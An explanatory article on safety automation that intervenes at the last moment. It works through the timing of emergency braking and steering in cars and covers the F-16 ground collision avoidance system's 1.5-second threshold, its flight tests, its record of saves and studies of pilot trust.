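# Automation that intervenes only at the last moment and the time it leaves people to act

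## How late intervention divides the available time between person and machine

Late intervention is a design principle for safety automation in which a person stays in control until waiting any longer would make a collision unavoidable, and the machine acts only at that point. Some automatic emergency braking systems, which brake a car by themselves when a crash is imminent, work this way. The F-16 fighter's ground collision avoidance system does too, and its designers worked to a threshold of about 1.5 seconds.

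Automation that acts late lengthens the time before intervention and shortens the time for correction. The time before intervention is the time a person has to act unaided before the automation takes control. The time for correction is the time a person has to put things right after the automation acts wrongly, fails to act or hands back control. The argument for waiting is that most situations that look dangerous end harmlessly because the driver brakes or the pilot pulls up, and a machine that stepped in sooner would only have got in the way. But if the machine fails to act at the last moment, or acts on a false reading, the person has almost no time to put things right.

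Engineers call the general arrangement run time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a filter. A person or a computer issues a command, and a separate mechanism passes it through unaltered if the outcome would be safe, or modifies or replaces it if not. The replacement can be abrupt. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), a paper on work with a research F-16, says that some existing mechanisms take all authority from the pilot and switch to a fixed backup manoeuvre.

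In this work, a car is safe only while it can still stop. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. It has not yet collided, but it is already unsafe because it will hit the wall in about 14 milliseconds and no brake can prevent that. A car stops being safe at the last avoidance point, the latest moment at which a given manoeuvre still prevents the collision. This point depends on the manoeuvre as well as the situation, so a machine that can only brake runs out of options at a different moment from one that can also steer.

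### Warnings, interventions and requests to take over

A warning leaves the person to work the controls, so it fails when the person cannot respond. In aviation, warning-only systems have saved many lives but do not help a pilot who is disoriented, distracted or unable to fly the aircraft, according to *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, open-source software documentation from the FAA VAIL Project.

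Designers can also tolerate different errors in warnings than in interventions. The Dutch road safety institute SWOV argues that an unnecessary warning does little harm as long as drivers still believe the system, because the driver remains in control. But abrupt braking for no reason can cause a crash with the traffic behind. Designers of automatic braking will therefore more often accept a missed intervention than an unnecessary one.

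Emergency braking also differs from automation that drives for minutes or hours at a time. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), published by the engineering society SAE International, is the standard reference for that distinction. It sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5 and leaves out both warnings and automatic emergency braking. Emergency braking provides "momentary intervention" and does not change the driver's role, whereas driving automation performs some or all of the driving on a sustained basis.

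At Level 3, or conditionally automated driving, the car does all the driving within set limits, but a person must take over after an alert or an evident malfunction. In the 2021 edition of *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, which SAE published jointly with the standards body ISO, a "fallback-ready user" takes over when the automation encounters a failure or reaches the limits of the conditions it can handle. If the user does not, the car may do something cruder, such as stop in its lane.

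Level 3 automation reverses the order of responsibility in emergency braking, where the person drives and the machine is the last resort. At Level 3 the machine drives until it cannot continue, and it signals the person to take over with a takeover request. The time budget is the time between that request and the moment when the automation stops coping or the car reaches the hazard. The designer grants this time for correction in advance, and it has to cover both the takeover time, which is the interval between the request and the person's first deliberate control input, and whatever the person must then do. A driver whom emergency braking overrides gets no such allowance, because the system's designers assume that this person was driving all along.

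### The last moment to brake and the last moment to steer

Time to collision is the number of seconds until impact if speed and course stay as they are. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, it equals the gap divided by the car's speed.

A car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant deceleration a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. Dividing that distance by v gives the time to collision, so the last avoidance point for braking is at v/(2a) seconds, which grows in proportion to speed. If the obstacle is moving in the same direction at a constant speed, v is the difference between the two speeds.

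For steering, the car has to move sideways by a distance y before it reaches the obstacle. At a constant sideways acceleration a_lat it covers y = ½ · a_lat · t², which gives a last avoidance point of about √(2y/a_lat) seconds. This time does not depend on speed, although a faster car covers more road during the swerve. Ackermann, Isermann and colleagues (2014), in *Collision avoidance with automatic braking and swerving*, use these two formulas and add 0.1 seconds to the second for the steering delay.

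For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) approaches a stopped car. The moving car can brake at 8 m/s² or avoid the stopped one by moving 1.8 metres sideways at 7 m/s².

- Braking must start at 20/(2 × 8) = 1.25 seconds before impact, when the gap is 25 metres.
- Steering must start at √(2 × 1.8/7), or about 0.72 seconds, when the gap is a little over 14 metres.
- A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes fully must notice the hazard by 2.75 seconds, at 55 metres.

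Between 1.25 and 0.72 seconds before impact, the driver can no longer avoid the crash by braking but can still steer clear. A system that acts only when the driver has no way out must wait through this half second. If it then brakes at full force, it has about 14.3 metres to slow the car, which hits at √(20² − 2 × 8 × 14.3), or about 13 m/s (47 km/h). The braking removes more than half of the energy of the crash.

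The two limits coincide when v/(2a) = √(2y/a_lat), or v = 2a · √(2y/a_lat). With the numbers above, this speed is about 11.5 m/s, or 41 km/h. Below it, a driver can leave braking until later than steering, so a system that waits for both limits can, in principle, still stop in time. Above it, such a system will collide unless it can steer. At 30 m/s, with braking alone, it would still hit at nearly 24 m/s.

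An early paper by Jansson, Johansson and Gustafsson, *Decision Making for Collision Avoidance Systems* (2002), describes a prototype, a Volvo V70, designed to brake only once the driver could no longer avoid a crash. They therefore called it a system for mitigating collisions. For an obstacle two metres wide, they estimated that the last chances to brake and to steer away coincide near 50 km/h. In tests against an inflatable car, at starting speeds of 30 to 70 km/h, the prototype cut its speed by 10 to 17 km/h. This was less than the 25 km/h in the worked example because the V70's brakes reached only 5 to 7 m/s² and took time to build up pressure.

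The crossing speed depends a good deal on the assumptions. Ackermann and colleagues assume a sideways move of 3.6 metres and braking at 9.81 m/s², and get 19.9 m/s. They note that steering is the later option only if there is somewhere to go. At the last moment to brake, their proposed system checks whether the next lane will be free at the last moment to steer. They simulated a car at 100 km/h closing on a very slow one, with braking limited to 5 m/s² to make the interval easier to see. With a clear lane, the system let the last moment to brake pass and swerved 1.2 seconds later. When a car at 150 km/h in the left lane would have blocked the swerve, it braked at once.

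*Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), a review of ways to measure danger on the road, generalises the calculation. It takes a list of manoeuvres, which may include accelerating hard, and finds the last moment at which each would still work. The latest of these moments defines the "time to react".

Real cars need more time than the simple formulas allow. In *Study of the Application of Steering Support Systems*, Esquer, Aparicio and colleagues (2017) calculated the braking limit with a short delay and a gradual rise to 10 m/s², and simulated a controlled lane change to find the steering limit. At 60 km/h, with a stationary car ahead, braking had to begin 1.09 seconds before collision and steering 1.01 seconds before. The formula v/(2a) gives 0.83 seconds for the same final deceleration, so the delay and build-up add about a quarter of a second to the braking time. In their results,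 braking can start later than steering below 30 km/h, and steering can start later above 60 km/h. Between those speeds, which can start later depends on how far sideways the car has to move.

Road grip matters even more. On a surface that halves the available deceleration, the braking limit in the worked example rises from 1.25 to 2.5 seconds. This is why Soica (2026), in *Beyond Time to Collision*, treats time to collision as an incomplete measure of danger, because it gives the moment of impact but doesn't show whether the brakes can still prevent it. On a dry road, a system that always triggers at 1.25 seconds would be on time at 20 m/s, more than half a second early at 10 m/s and more than half a second late at 30 m/s.

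### What the person can do with each interval

Suppose the driver in the example can first see the stopped car four seconds before impact. Steering is the last way to avoid the crash, and it must begin at least 0.72 seconds before impact. That leaves 3.28 seconds in which the driver or the system can prevent the crash, and the moment at which the system acts divides that time between them. The table shows three possible settings and what happens in each case if the system fails to act.

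| System should act at | Time before intervention | Time for correction | A driver who starts to react only at the failure, and needs 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.75 s | 1.25 s | 2.03 s | can just stop, or can steer clear |
| 1.25 s | 2.75 s | 0.53 s | hits the car before reacting |
| 0.72 s | 3.28 s | none | has no way left to avoid the crash |

Each second the designer adds to one column is taken from the other. The last column, though, describes a driver who has left the braking to the car. An attentive driver would have braked before the system intervened and would not have needed it. Late intervention therefore suits a person who is awake, watching and willing to act, but the long interval before it is of no use to a person who is waiting for the machine to act.

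If a car travelling at 20 m/s brakes at 8 m/s² for an obstacle that does not exist, it will lose 12 m/s in the 1.5 seconds a driver might need to override it. The danger is a collision from behind, so the time available to correct the mistake depends on how closely the next car follows. Intervening late makes such errors more violent, because a system can wait longest only if it then uses its strongest manoeuvre. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) explicitly requires an aircraft's recovery to use the largest command allowed and its flight path to just touch the edge of the protected zone above the ground.

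### Trust, overreliance and disuse

Whether a person uses the time before intervention depends partly on what they expect of the machine. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust usually goes together with reliance, which is a behaviour, but an operator may trust a machine and still have no time to switch it on. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Lee and See call it overtrust when it exceeds that level and distrust when it falls short.

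Overreliance means leaving a task to automation that cannot be counted on to do it. Parasuraman and Riley, who set out these terms in 1997, class it as misuse. They define disuse as the neglect or underuse of automation, and name false alarms as a common cause. A driver who looks at a phone because the car "will brake anyway" is overrelying on it. Turning automatic braking off after a few unnecessary stops is disuse, and the driver loses its protection when it would have worked.

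Giving people more time to correct an error does not by itself prevent overreliance on automation. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours without the crew intervening, and then ran aground.

Late intervention probably makes it harder for people to calibrate their trust in a system. A system that acts only in the last second before a crash may not act once in years of ordinary driving, so its owner has little experience to judge it by. People learn more about a system that intervenes frequently, though the interventions may also make them want to switch it off.

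### Acting early or acting late

Kovaceva, Murgovski and colleagues (2023), in *Critical Zones for Comfortable Collision Avoidance with a Leading Vehicle*, describe the usual design problem. The system must intervene early enough to avoid the crash, but a driver who could still have avoided it comfortably will regard the intervention as a nuisance. They describe three kinds of trigger in use: a fixed time to collision, the point of no return, and the boundary of what drivers find comfortable. The comfort boundary comes earlier than the physical limit. If 4 m/s² were the hardest braking a driver would willingly choose, the boundary for braking in the worked example would lie at 2.5 seconds, and a system that waited for it would still have 1.25 seconds left before the physical limit. This assumes that the designer can calculate the boundary correctly. Kovaceva and colleagues compared four mathematical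 models of a car and found that the three simpler ones gave the wrong intervention time under some conditions.

Because real emergencies are rare, designers are pushed towards systems that act late. Parasuraman and Riley observe that designers often set the balance between false alarms and missed events without considering how seldom the event occurs. In an invented example, if one approach to another car in 100,000 is a true emergency and a system misjudges one harmless approach in 1,000, it will intervene wrongly about 100 times for each time it is right. Even a very accurate system can therefore be wrong most of the times it acts. Waiting improves the ratio because more of the harmless approaches resolve themselves with every tenth of a second.

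Jansson and colleagues say the two aims, avoiding all collisions and never intervening wrongly, are mutually exclusive. They rank the second higher because drivers must accept the system and the law does not allow it to create hazards of its own. In *A Multilevel Collision Mitigation Approach*, Hillenbrand, Spieker and Kroschel (2006) likewise weigh the potential benefit against the risks of losing driver acceptance and incurring product liability. Their design lets the manufacturer choose the balance.

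Close to the limit, even a short delay has serious consequences. In the worked example, full braking at 1.25 seconds stops the car just short of the obstacle, but full braking a tenth of a second later ends in a crash at 5.7 m/s, about 20 km/h. A slow sensor can easily add that much delay, and a slightly wet road can easily lengthen the stopping distance enough to have the same effect.

Waiting until the last moment does not remove every unwanted intervention. A later threshold reduces nuisance activations, in which the system works as designed but acts when the operator finds it unnecessary or too early. It does not help with erroneous activations, in which a fault or false reading triggers the system when there is no threat. When Jansson and colleagues drove their prototype through ordinary traffic with the brakes disconnected from the system, it still sometimes issued false braking commands,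 mainly at low speed with many objects close to the sensors. They traced these errors to false measurements and to objects the system had only just begun to track.

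## The F-16 ground collision system and its 1.5-second threshold

Between 2000 and 2013, the US military lost 17 F-16s and 14 pilots in crashes that an automatic pull-up could have prevented, according to Suplisson's *Optimal Recovery Trajectories for Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto GCAS)* (2015). In such crashes, a fully working aircraft hits the ground because the pilot is disoriented, has lost track of the situation, is concentrating on a target or is incapacitated. A hard turn can incapacitate a fighter pilot by driving blood away from the brain. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (Altunkaya and Özkol, 2025) cites research that puts the resulting blackout and recovery at 28 seconds.

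F-16s had a ground warning system in the 1990s, but a Pentagon safety council found in 2006 that the rate at which US fighters flew into the ground had not changed significantly in 40 years. The council concluded that only an automatic system would reduce the rate enough. The Air Force, NASA and the F-16's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, had been testing one, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), since 1984. By the end of 2014, the Air Force had installed it on all operational F-16s of two production versions, Block 40 and Block 50.

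### How the system works

Auto GCAS runs in the background and repeats one calculation throughout the flight.

1. It takes the aircraft's position from satellite navigation and looks up the ground around and ahead of it in a digital terrain database, as the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology* describes. Such a database is a grid of points, each with a longitude, a latitude and a height.
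2. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now.
3. It compares that path with the terrain plus a safety buffer.
4. If the two touch, the autopilot rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity, until the aircraft is clear.
5. It returns control to the pilot.

The second step makes the intervention late because Auto GCAS tests an escape maneuver, whereas a simpler alarm would extend the aircraft's present course and react when that course met the ground. An F-16 can therefore dive steeply at a mountain without triggering the system, as long as a pull-up begun at that moment would still clear the mountain. According to the Air Force Reserve Command, the system acts at the instant the predicted path touches the terrain profile.

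The system always uses the same manoeuvre, so the algorithm only has to work out when to start it. At low speed, when the wings cannot produce 5 g, the system allows for a weaker pull, down to 2 g. One fixed manoeuvre is enough for a fighter, which can climb over almost anything, but not for aircraft that climb poorly.

The pilot can override a recovery, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, and can switch the system off. A pilot who is watching the head-up display, the glass screen in the pilot's line of sight, can see an intervention coming. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes two arrow-shaped marks on the display that move toward each other as the aircraft approaches the trigger point.

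### Why saving the aircraft ranks third

The designers gave the system three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions with the ground.

"Do no harm" means above all that the system must never fly a safe aircraft into terrain. It may act only when the manoeuvre is almost certain not to make things worse. Altunkaya and Özkol add that a recovery must not injure the pilot, overstress the airframe or put the aircraft out of control, and that the pilot must still be able to intervene.

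The second requirement ranks above the third because the pilot can turn the system off. Suplisson writes that if the system pulled up while an alert pilot still had time to recover, it would count as an impediment to the mission even if it had prevented a crash, and the pilot might turn it off. Fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose, so a system with a large safety margin would interrupt them often.

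A system that acts later can prevent more crashes overall if pilots are less likely to switch it off. Suppose an early-acting version could prevent 98% of crashes, but irritated pilots so much that they flew with it off 30% of the time. A late-acting version could prevent only 90%, but pilots always left it on. If crashes were equally likely with the system on or off, the early version would prevent about 69% of them and the late version 90%. In practice the early version would probably do even worse, because pilots would be most tempted to switch it off for low flying, when they need it most.

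Some evidence also suggests that most emergencies of this kind end safely without help. *Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year*, a Popular Science article, reports that the Air Force Safety Center recorded eight cases of pilots losing consciousness under g-forces in the 2020 fiscal year. Auto GCAS activated in two. The other six, some of them in aircraft other than the F-16, ended with no injury or damage. A system that took over whenever a pilot lost consciousness would have intervened in all eight.

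A later trigger leaves less room for errors in the map, the position or the predicted pull-up, so by adopting this ranking the designers accepted that the system would not save some aircraft that an earlier trigger would. They aimed to prevent up to 98% of the accidents in the historical record.

### The flight tests

To avoid impeding the pilot, the designers had to know when an alert pilot would already have pulled up. They determined this in test flights at Edwards Air Force Base in California from January to October 1997, during a joint American and Swedish programme.

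Several test pilots flew a modified F-16 towards the ground and triggered a recovery at the lowest height at which they felt comfortable. A test aid on the aircraft, which they could trigger at any time, then flew the recovery. From a dive, it performed the same roll and 5 g pull-up as Auto GCAS. This made the recoveries repeatable and kept differences in flying technique from affecting the results. If a pilot had been comfortable with one run, the next began from the same conditions and the pilot triggered the recovery at a lower height.

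After each recovery, the pilot rated their anxiety as a check on the timing, because, as Lyons and colleagues explain, a pilot could start a little sooner or later than intended. A calm pilot had probably pulled up before reaching the limit, while a frightened pilot had probably pulled up after it.

The engineers then compared the ratings with the time left in each run. Suplisson calls this "Time Available", the F-16's version of available reaction time. It reaches zero at the last moment when the planned recovery would still clear the ground. The threshold between a nuisance and an acceptable recovery was 1.5 seconds. If the system acted with more time than that left, pilots could see it as interfering.

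The 1.5 seconds is therefore a comfort boundary like the one researchers calculate for car drivers, except that the engineers measured it by having people approach the real hazard. The sample was narrow, since the pilots were all experts who were wide awake and knew they were diving at the ground. Ordinary squadron pilots might well prefer to pull up sooner. That would make a trigger at 1.5 seconds even less likely to annoy them, so the choice of test pilots probably favored the second requirement over the third.

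It is less clear how far the 1.5-second threshold applies to other aircraft. Lyons and colleagues say that the timing criterion stays the same for every type, because the strength of the manoeuvre already reflects what the aircraft can do. Suplisson, who was designing a system for large military aircraft, treats the threshold for those aircraft as unknown and calls for a similar series of flight tests on each type.

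### Why the threshold is a time and not a height

Earlier attempts to define a nuisance had used distance above the ground. The trouble with height is that a safe height depends on how the aircraft is flying. If an aircraft pulls up at n times gravity from a dive at angle γ, with constant speed V and its wings already level, it loses a height of

(V²/g) · ln[(n − cos γ)/(n − 1)]

before it stops descending. The table applies this to a 5 g pull-up at 200 m/s (720 km/h), leaving out the safety buffer and the time the controls take to respond.

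| Dive angle | Height lost in the pull-up | Height when 1.5 s remain | Time to collision at that height |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 15 m | 68 m | 1.9 s |
| 30° | 134 m | 284 m | 2.8 s |
| 60° | 480 m | 740 m | 4.3 s |

No single trigger height works for all three dives. A trigger at 740 metres would suit the steep dive but make low flying impossible, while one at 68 metres would suit the shallow dive but come more than 400 metres too late in the steep one. Time to collision is not much better, because it ranges from 1.9 to 4.3 seconds at the right moment to act, whereas the time left before the escape stops working is the same in every row.

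Two real recoveries show the same spread. When F-16 pilots lost consciousness over Nevada in January and July 2020, Auto GCAS took over at about 2,600 feet (790 metres) above the ground in the first case and about 4,000 feet (1,220 metres) in the second. The Safety Center told Popular Science that the system calculated, from each aircraft's speed and flight path, that it had to act immediately at those heights.

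### What the "nuisance budget" measures

Published accounts describe the 1.5 seconds differently. In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues treat the "budget" as a trigger setting, with the system acting when 1.5 seconds remain to avoid hitting the ground. Lyons and colleagues define the nuisance budget as the interval between the point when a recovery would no longer be a nuisance and the point when the aircraft's strongest recovery would just clear the ground. These are the same 1.5 seconds, since Koltai and colleagues give the time when the interval starts and Lyons and colleagues give its length.

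Accounts still differ on when the system acts within the interval. Suplisson writes that the designers meant the recovery to begin only after the aircraft had crossed the 1.5-second boundary. On that reading, the system acts no earlier than 1.5 seconds and may act somewhat later. This fits the description of a trigger that fires when the predicted path touches the terrain. If the stored terrain includes a buffer, the path touches it with a little time left before the true last avoidance point.

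If the system fails to act when it should, a pilot has at most 1.5 seconds to notice and start the same pull-up. A harder pull-up leaves more time. In the 60° dive in the table, a pilot who pulled 7 g would need only about 326 metres, which adds 0.9 seconds, but the extra time helps only a pilot who is awake and watching the ground.

A needless activation is easier to survive in an F-16 than in a car. The aircraft climbs away from the ground, and the pilot has time to override the system unless another aircraft is in the way.

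### A formal definition of a nuisance-free recovery

Lyons and colleagues report that pilots accept an automatic recovery if it is both "aggressive" and "timely". Engineers have turned these two words into mathematics. In the version that Altunkaya and Özkol use, a recovery is nuisance-free if it meets two conditions:

- **Timely:** min |h_aircraft(t) − h_terrain(t)| = h_buffer, where the minimum is taken over the whole recovery. At its closest, the aircraft is exactly one buffer height above the ground.
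- **Aggressive:** u(t) = u_max or u_min from the start of the recovery until the closest approach. At least one control command, such as the pitch rate (how fast the nose rises), stays at its permitted limit for that whole time.

Only a full-strength recovery at the last moment satisfies both conditions. A gentle pull-up that starts early can skim the buffer, but the pilot will feel that there was time to wait and then pull harder. A full-strength pull-up that starts early will pass well above the buffer, which the first condition forbids.

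The margin in the definition is a height, which Altunkaya and Özkol set at 100 metres, rather than a time of 1.5 seconds, so the definition does not always agree with the flight tests. At 200 m/s, an aircraft in a 60° dive falls 100 metres in about 0.6 seconds, so a recovery that just touches the buffer starts 0.6 seconds before the true last moment. In a 10° dive at the same speed, the fall takes 2.9 seconds, so the recovery would start much too early by the test pilots' standard, even though it satisfies the equations. The two standards agree only when the aircraft is descending at about 67 m/s.

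### A design based on control barrier functions

Most published designs work like the F-16's, by repeatedly predicting an escape path, which takes a lot of computing. Altunkaya and Özkol propose a method that needs only the aircraft's present state. It uses a control barrier function, a quantity that stays positive as long as the aircraft is safe. Here the quantity is the height above the buffer, and the controller enforces this rule:

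vertical acceleration + k₂ × climb rate + k₁ × height above buffer ≥ 0

In a descent the climb rate is negative, so the middle term lowers the sum while the last term raises it. The rule has no effect high above the ground. As the aircraft gets lower, the sum reaches zero, and the controller must then supply enough upward acceleration to keep it there. At every instant the controller chooses the pitch rate closest to the pilot's command that still satisfies the rule, so it leaves the command unchanged while the pilot is flying safely.

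The two gains, k₁ and k₂, determine how late the controller acts. Altunkaya and Özkol set k₁ = k₂²/4, which brings the aircraft down to the buffer quickly without overshooting or bobbing up and down. For an aircraft in a steady descent at 100 m/s, with k₁ = 4 and k₂ = 4, the rule takes effect 100 metres above the buffer and the upward acceleration it requires peaks at about 7.5 g. With k₁ = 16 and k₂ = 8, it takes effect at 50 metres and requires about 15 g, which no fighter can deliver.

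The best gains therefore depend on the situation. Altunkaya and Özkol computed them in advance for a grid of bank angles, pitch angles and speeds. For each point, they looked for gains that produced a strong, continuous pull and brought the lowest point of the aircraft's path as close as possible to the buffer. A second controller reduces the command if it would stall or overstress the aircraft, and a third rolls the wings level.

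A simulated F-16 flew 850 random dives to test the design. The aircraft started between 1,000 and 5,000 metres up, at 200 to 350 m/s, with the nose 10 to 75 degrees below the horizon and the wings banked up to 150 degrees. It avoided the ground in 849 of them, and the average lowest point was 100 metres, the height of the buffer.

The one crash began at 1,121 metres and 330 m/s, with the nose 65 degrees down and the wings banked at 97 degrees. The aircraft pulled 9 g for about six seconds and still hit the ground. By the formula above, a 9 g pull-up from such a dive loses about 770 metres of height even with the wings level, and each second spent rolling them level adds almost 300 metres. The aircraft had probably passed its last avoidance point, or was very close to it, when the simulation began, so no choice of gains would have made much difference.

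In a separate test, a simulated pilot kept pushing the aircraft towards the ground. The controller overrode the pilot, gave control back once the danger had passed and then had to override again, so its commands switched rapidly back and forth. Altunkaya and Özkol argue that nobody can expect a nuisance-free recovery when the pilot keeps diving towards the ground.

The 99.88% success rate is not comparable to the 98% that the F-16's designers aimed for. Their figure refers to real accidents, whereas the 850 dives were simulated over perfectly flat ground, with an accurate model of the aircraft and no map or navigation errors, so they could not produce erroneous activations. Two further runs used smooth, artificial hills. The simulations also involved no pilot. Altunkaya and Özkol judged the recoveries nuisance-free by comparing the shape of the commands with an ideal one, whereas in the 1997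 tests, the people in the aircraft were asked.

### The record in service

Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, credits Auto GCAS with 12 saves since late 2014, involving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (NEWSru.co.il, 2026) reports that a company executive gave the same totals as minimums in December 2026. The Air Force Safety Center has confirmed some of the cases, including both over Nevada.

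In those two cases, the pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped with it, but the Safety Center judged that they would have acted too late on their own. Similarly, a student pilot with the Arizona Air National Guard passed out in a high-speed manoeuvre, woke as the aircraft was righting itself and pulled harder.

The F-22 fighter has a version of the system that works differently, and its saves are less clear-cut. The Safety Center counts three, but Lockheed Martin is sure of only one, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022). In one of the three incidents, the aircraft was descending at 9,400 feet per minute when a warning sounded at 1,540 feet above sea level. The pilot levelled out at 1,430 feet before the automation took over, so the incident is a save only if a warning counts as one.

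The tally counts only successes. It leaves out crashes that the system failed to prevent, unwanted pull-ups and flights with the system switched off, so it doesn't give a success rate. Seventeen F-16s were lost between 2000 and 2013, about 1.2 a year, and the system has made 12 saves since late 2014, about one a year. If pilots have been getting into trouble about as often as before, this rough comparison suggests that the system is catching most of the cases. In 2006 the Pentagon forecast that the system would save 17 F-16s and 11 pilots between 2011 and 2025, which was too high for aircraft and slightly too low for pilots.

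The saves have also become rarer. Lockheed Martin's count of saved aircraft was ten in 2021 and has risen by only two since. The cause could be fewer flying hours, better training or, given such small numbers, chance.

More than 600 Block 40 and 50 F-16s now carry the system, according to Lockheed Martin, and in 2021 the Air Force planned to start fitting it to over 300 older F-16s in early 2022. Israel has ordered it for its F-16s under a contract worth tens of millions of dollars. The F-35 was due to receive it around 2026, but the programme began installing it in 2019 (Lockheed Martin, 2019), and by 2021, 98% of the Air Force's F-35s had it. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) puts the eventual F-35 fleet at more than 3,200 aircraft, and the F-35 programme office expects the system to prevent more than 26 ground collisions over the fleet's lifetime. All 12 aircraft that Lockheed Martin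 counts as saved so far are F-16s.

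## What fighter pilots say about a system that takes control

Auto GCAS protects only pilots who leave it switched on, so its success depends on whether they accept a system that takes the controls from them. Pilots disliked the idea at first, according to Joseph Lyons, an Air Force Research Laboratory psychologist quoted in an Air University article. Researchers interviewed test pilots who had worked on the system, then followed ordinary squadron pilots for several years after it entered service in 2014.

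### The test pilots and the squadron pilots

The first study ran from 2012 to 2014 (Lachance, 2015, *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems*). It included 15 experimental test pilots, 14 men and one woman, aged 28 to 65, who had all flown with Auto GCAS at least once. They filled in an online questionnaire and then gave interviews of 20 minutes to an hour. The researchers also watched test missions and joined the pilots at conferences and meals. Koltai and colleagues and Lyons and colleagues both report on these 15 pilots, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. Koltai and colleagues warn that pilots who helped develop a system may see it too favourably, and that such interviews cannot establish what causes trust.

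Six months after the system entered service, *Human-Machine Trust Research* (Lyons, 2015) still described acceptance among operational pilots as largely unknown. The Air Force sent out a survey the next month and planned visits to F-16 bases in the United States, Italy and South Korea. *Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021) summarises three yearly rounds of this work between 2015 and 2018, in which about 500 F-16 pilots took part.

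| Round | Survey responses | Interviews | Pilots who had experienced an activation | Trust in the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 142 | 168 | about 10% | highly variable, moderate at best |
| Second | 100 | 131 | about 20% | moderate to high |
| Third | 77 | 103 | about 34% | very high and universal |

Lyons describes these levels of trust in words and gives no scores. The number of survey responses also fell by nearly half. If pilots who disliked the system were the most likely to stop answering, the third round would overstate trust in it. Still, the change is large, and it came as more pilots gained direct experience of the system.

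*A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) covers the first year's interviews and concludes that pilots generally received the system well and trusted it appropriately. This sounds more positive than "moderate at best", but both descriptions can be right, since moderate trust may be appropriate for a system that few of its users have seen work.

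### The reasons pilots give

Test pilots trusted Auto GCAS mainly because it avoided nuisance activations. They said it did not act sooner than they would have. The 1.5-second threshold was meant to achieve this, but it was based on other test pilots' judgements, so their agreement is not surprising. Squadron pilots were less fully satisfied. In the second round they were increasingly concerned about a new kind of nuisance activation, and by the third round a fix was on its way.

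Pilots also recognised the manoeuvre, because they are trained to avoid hitting the ground in the same way. Squadron pilots became more familiar with it after the Air Force told them to use the Pilot Activated Recovery System in training. This function lets a pilot start an automatic recovery manually, so pilots could experience one without being in danger.

The arrow-shaped marks on the head-up display, which pilots call chevrons, helped make the system predictable because they meet at the moment the recovery begins. Squadron pilots already viewed the chevrons very positively in the first round.

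Squadron pilots relied on stories about the system because few of them had seen it work, as test pilots had. In the first survey, about 12% of the 142 pilots reported experiencing an activation. News of an early save raised trust, and the turning point in the second round was a video of the system saving a student pilot. By the third round, the video was "kind of legendary", in Lyons's words, and another save, of a student and an instructor, had removed most of the remaining doubt.

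The system also had many faults early on, which made pilots uncertain. Ho and colleagues found that pilots attributed these faults to hardware problems, which may have protected their trust in the design. A mechanic can replace a failed part, but a pilot who thinks the system misjudges the ground has reason to turn it off.

Most of the test pilots strongly agreed that they had good working relationships with the engineers and managers who built the system, and they said that their high opinion of these teams increased their trust in it before anyone had flown with it. They were also more inclined to trust a new technology if a fellow pilot presented it than if a manager or an engineer did. The high standing of the test community similarly increased squadron pilots' trust.

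Rumours could lower pilots' trust in Auto GCAS. Koltai and colleagues heard gossip that it did not work, although none of the aircraft that had crashed carried it. Some pilots thought they had flown with it when they had flown with other systems. A few people in the Air Force even believed that crashing into the ground weeded out weak pilots.

Nearly every test pilot mentioned a colleague who had died in such a crash, yet several described the system as something other pilots needed and did not mention their own safety. Koltai and colleagues see a risk that pilots who think this way will not use the system. A pilot who never expects to need it has little reason to tolerate even one unwanted pull-up.

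### What the survey of 142 pilots adds

In the first survey, pilots' trust was related to how well they thought the system performed, how much benefit they saw in it, and their "perfect automation schema", a person's general belief that machines work almost without error and that one that makes a mistake is broken. Each factor was related to trust after controlling for the other two. Part of a pilot's trust in Auto GCAS therefore seems to come from attitudes to machines in general, which no choice of threshold would change.

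Researchers have also fitted a technology acceptance model to survey answers from 142 operational F-16 pilots. In such models, people use a technology if they find it useful, and they find it more useful if it is easy to use. The researchers estimated both links at once with structural equation modelling, which fits a set of connected equations to the answers. Perceived usefulness was strongly related to use of the system. Perceived ease of use was only moderately related to perceived usefulness, perhaps because pilots have so little to do when a system runs in the background.

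The 142 pilots in the two analyses are almost certainly the same people, because the number and the population match and only one of the three yearly surveys had 142 responses. The acceptance model therefore does not independently confirm the other analysis. Because the pilots answered only once, it also cannot show whether finding the system useful leads pilots to leave it on or the reverse.

### Whether acting late is what earns the trust

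No study has varied the threshold and measured how much pilots trusted the system. The 1997 flight tests came closest, because pilots triggered recoveries at different moments, but the engineers asked them about their anxiety during a single dive, not their trust in a system they would fly with for years. A proper test would give similar groups of pilots the same recovery in a simulator, with a threshold of 1.5 seconds for one group and perhaps 3 seconds for another, and compare how much they trusted the system and how often they switched it off.

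So far, the evidence for intervening late is mostly what pilots say. It deserves some weight because the test pilots ranked avoiding unnecessary recoveries first, and their concern was practical. According to Lyons and colleagues, the pilots above all did not want automation to interfere on a military mission, and they became much more accepting once they had seen that the system would not interfere.

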